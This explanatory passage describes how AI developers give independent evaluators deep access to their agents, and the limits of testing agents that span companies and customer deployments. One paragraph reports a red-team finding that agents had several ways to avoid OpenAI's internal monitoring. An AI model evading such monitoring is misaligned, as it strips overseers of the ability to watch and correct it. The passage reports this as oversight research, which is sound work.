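Before autumn 2026, outsiders who wanted to study a developer's agents often depended on one-off arrangements. One was the six-day inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. Redwood Research notes that the investigators took no payment from OpenAI for this work.

The new arrangements last longer. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR employees would have access similar to that of its own staff. It compares these employees to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

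OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that set the scope of each organisation's work. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Testers with deep access to a company's systems can find problems that a system card would not reveal. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR describes a three-week test by one of its researchers and one from Redwood Research. They found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. They also found that, when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all such runs of its most capable models.

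All of this happens at the first of the three levels, where one company runs the agents and can open its records. An assessor at Anthropic can study thousands of Claude agents working together, but has no such access to the OpenAI agents that the Claude agents may encounter in a customer's mailbox. METR now works inside both companies and would be a natural choice to run a joint test. It would need permission from both, and rules on what each company could learn about the other.

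Even a joint test at the laboratories would leave out their customers, the firms that deploy the agents. These firms write many of the agents' instructions, choose their tools and fill their memories, so assessors would also need the firms' cooperation to reproduce the networks that people use. A marketplace could make that cooperation a condition of entry and pay an independent assessor to run the tests, but nobody can require it on the open web.
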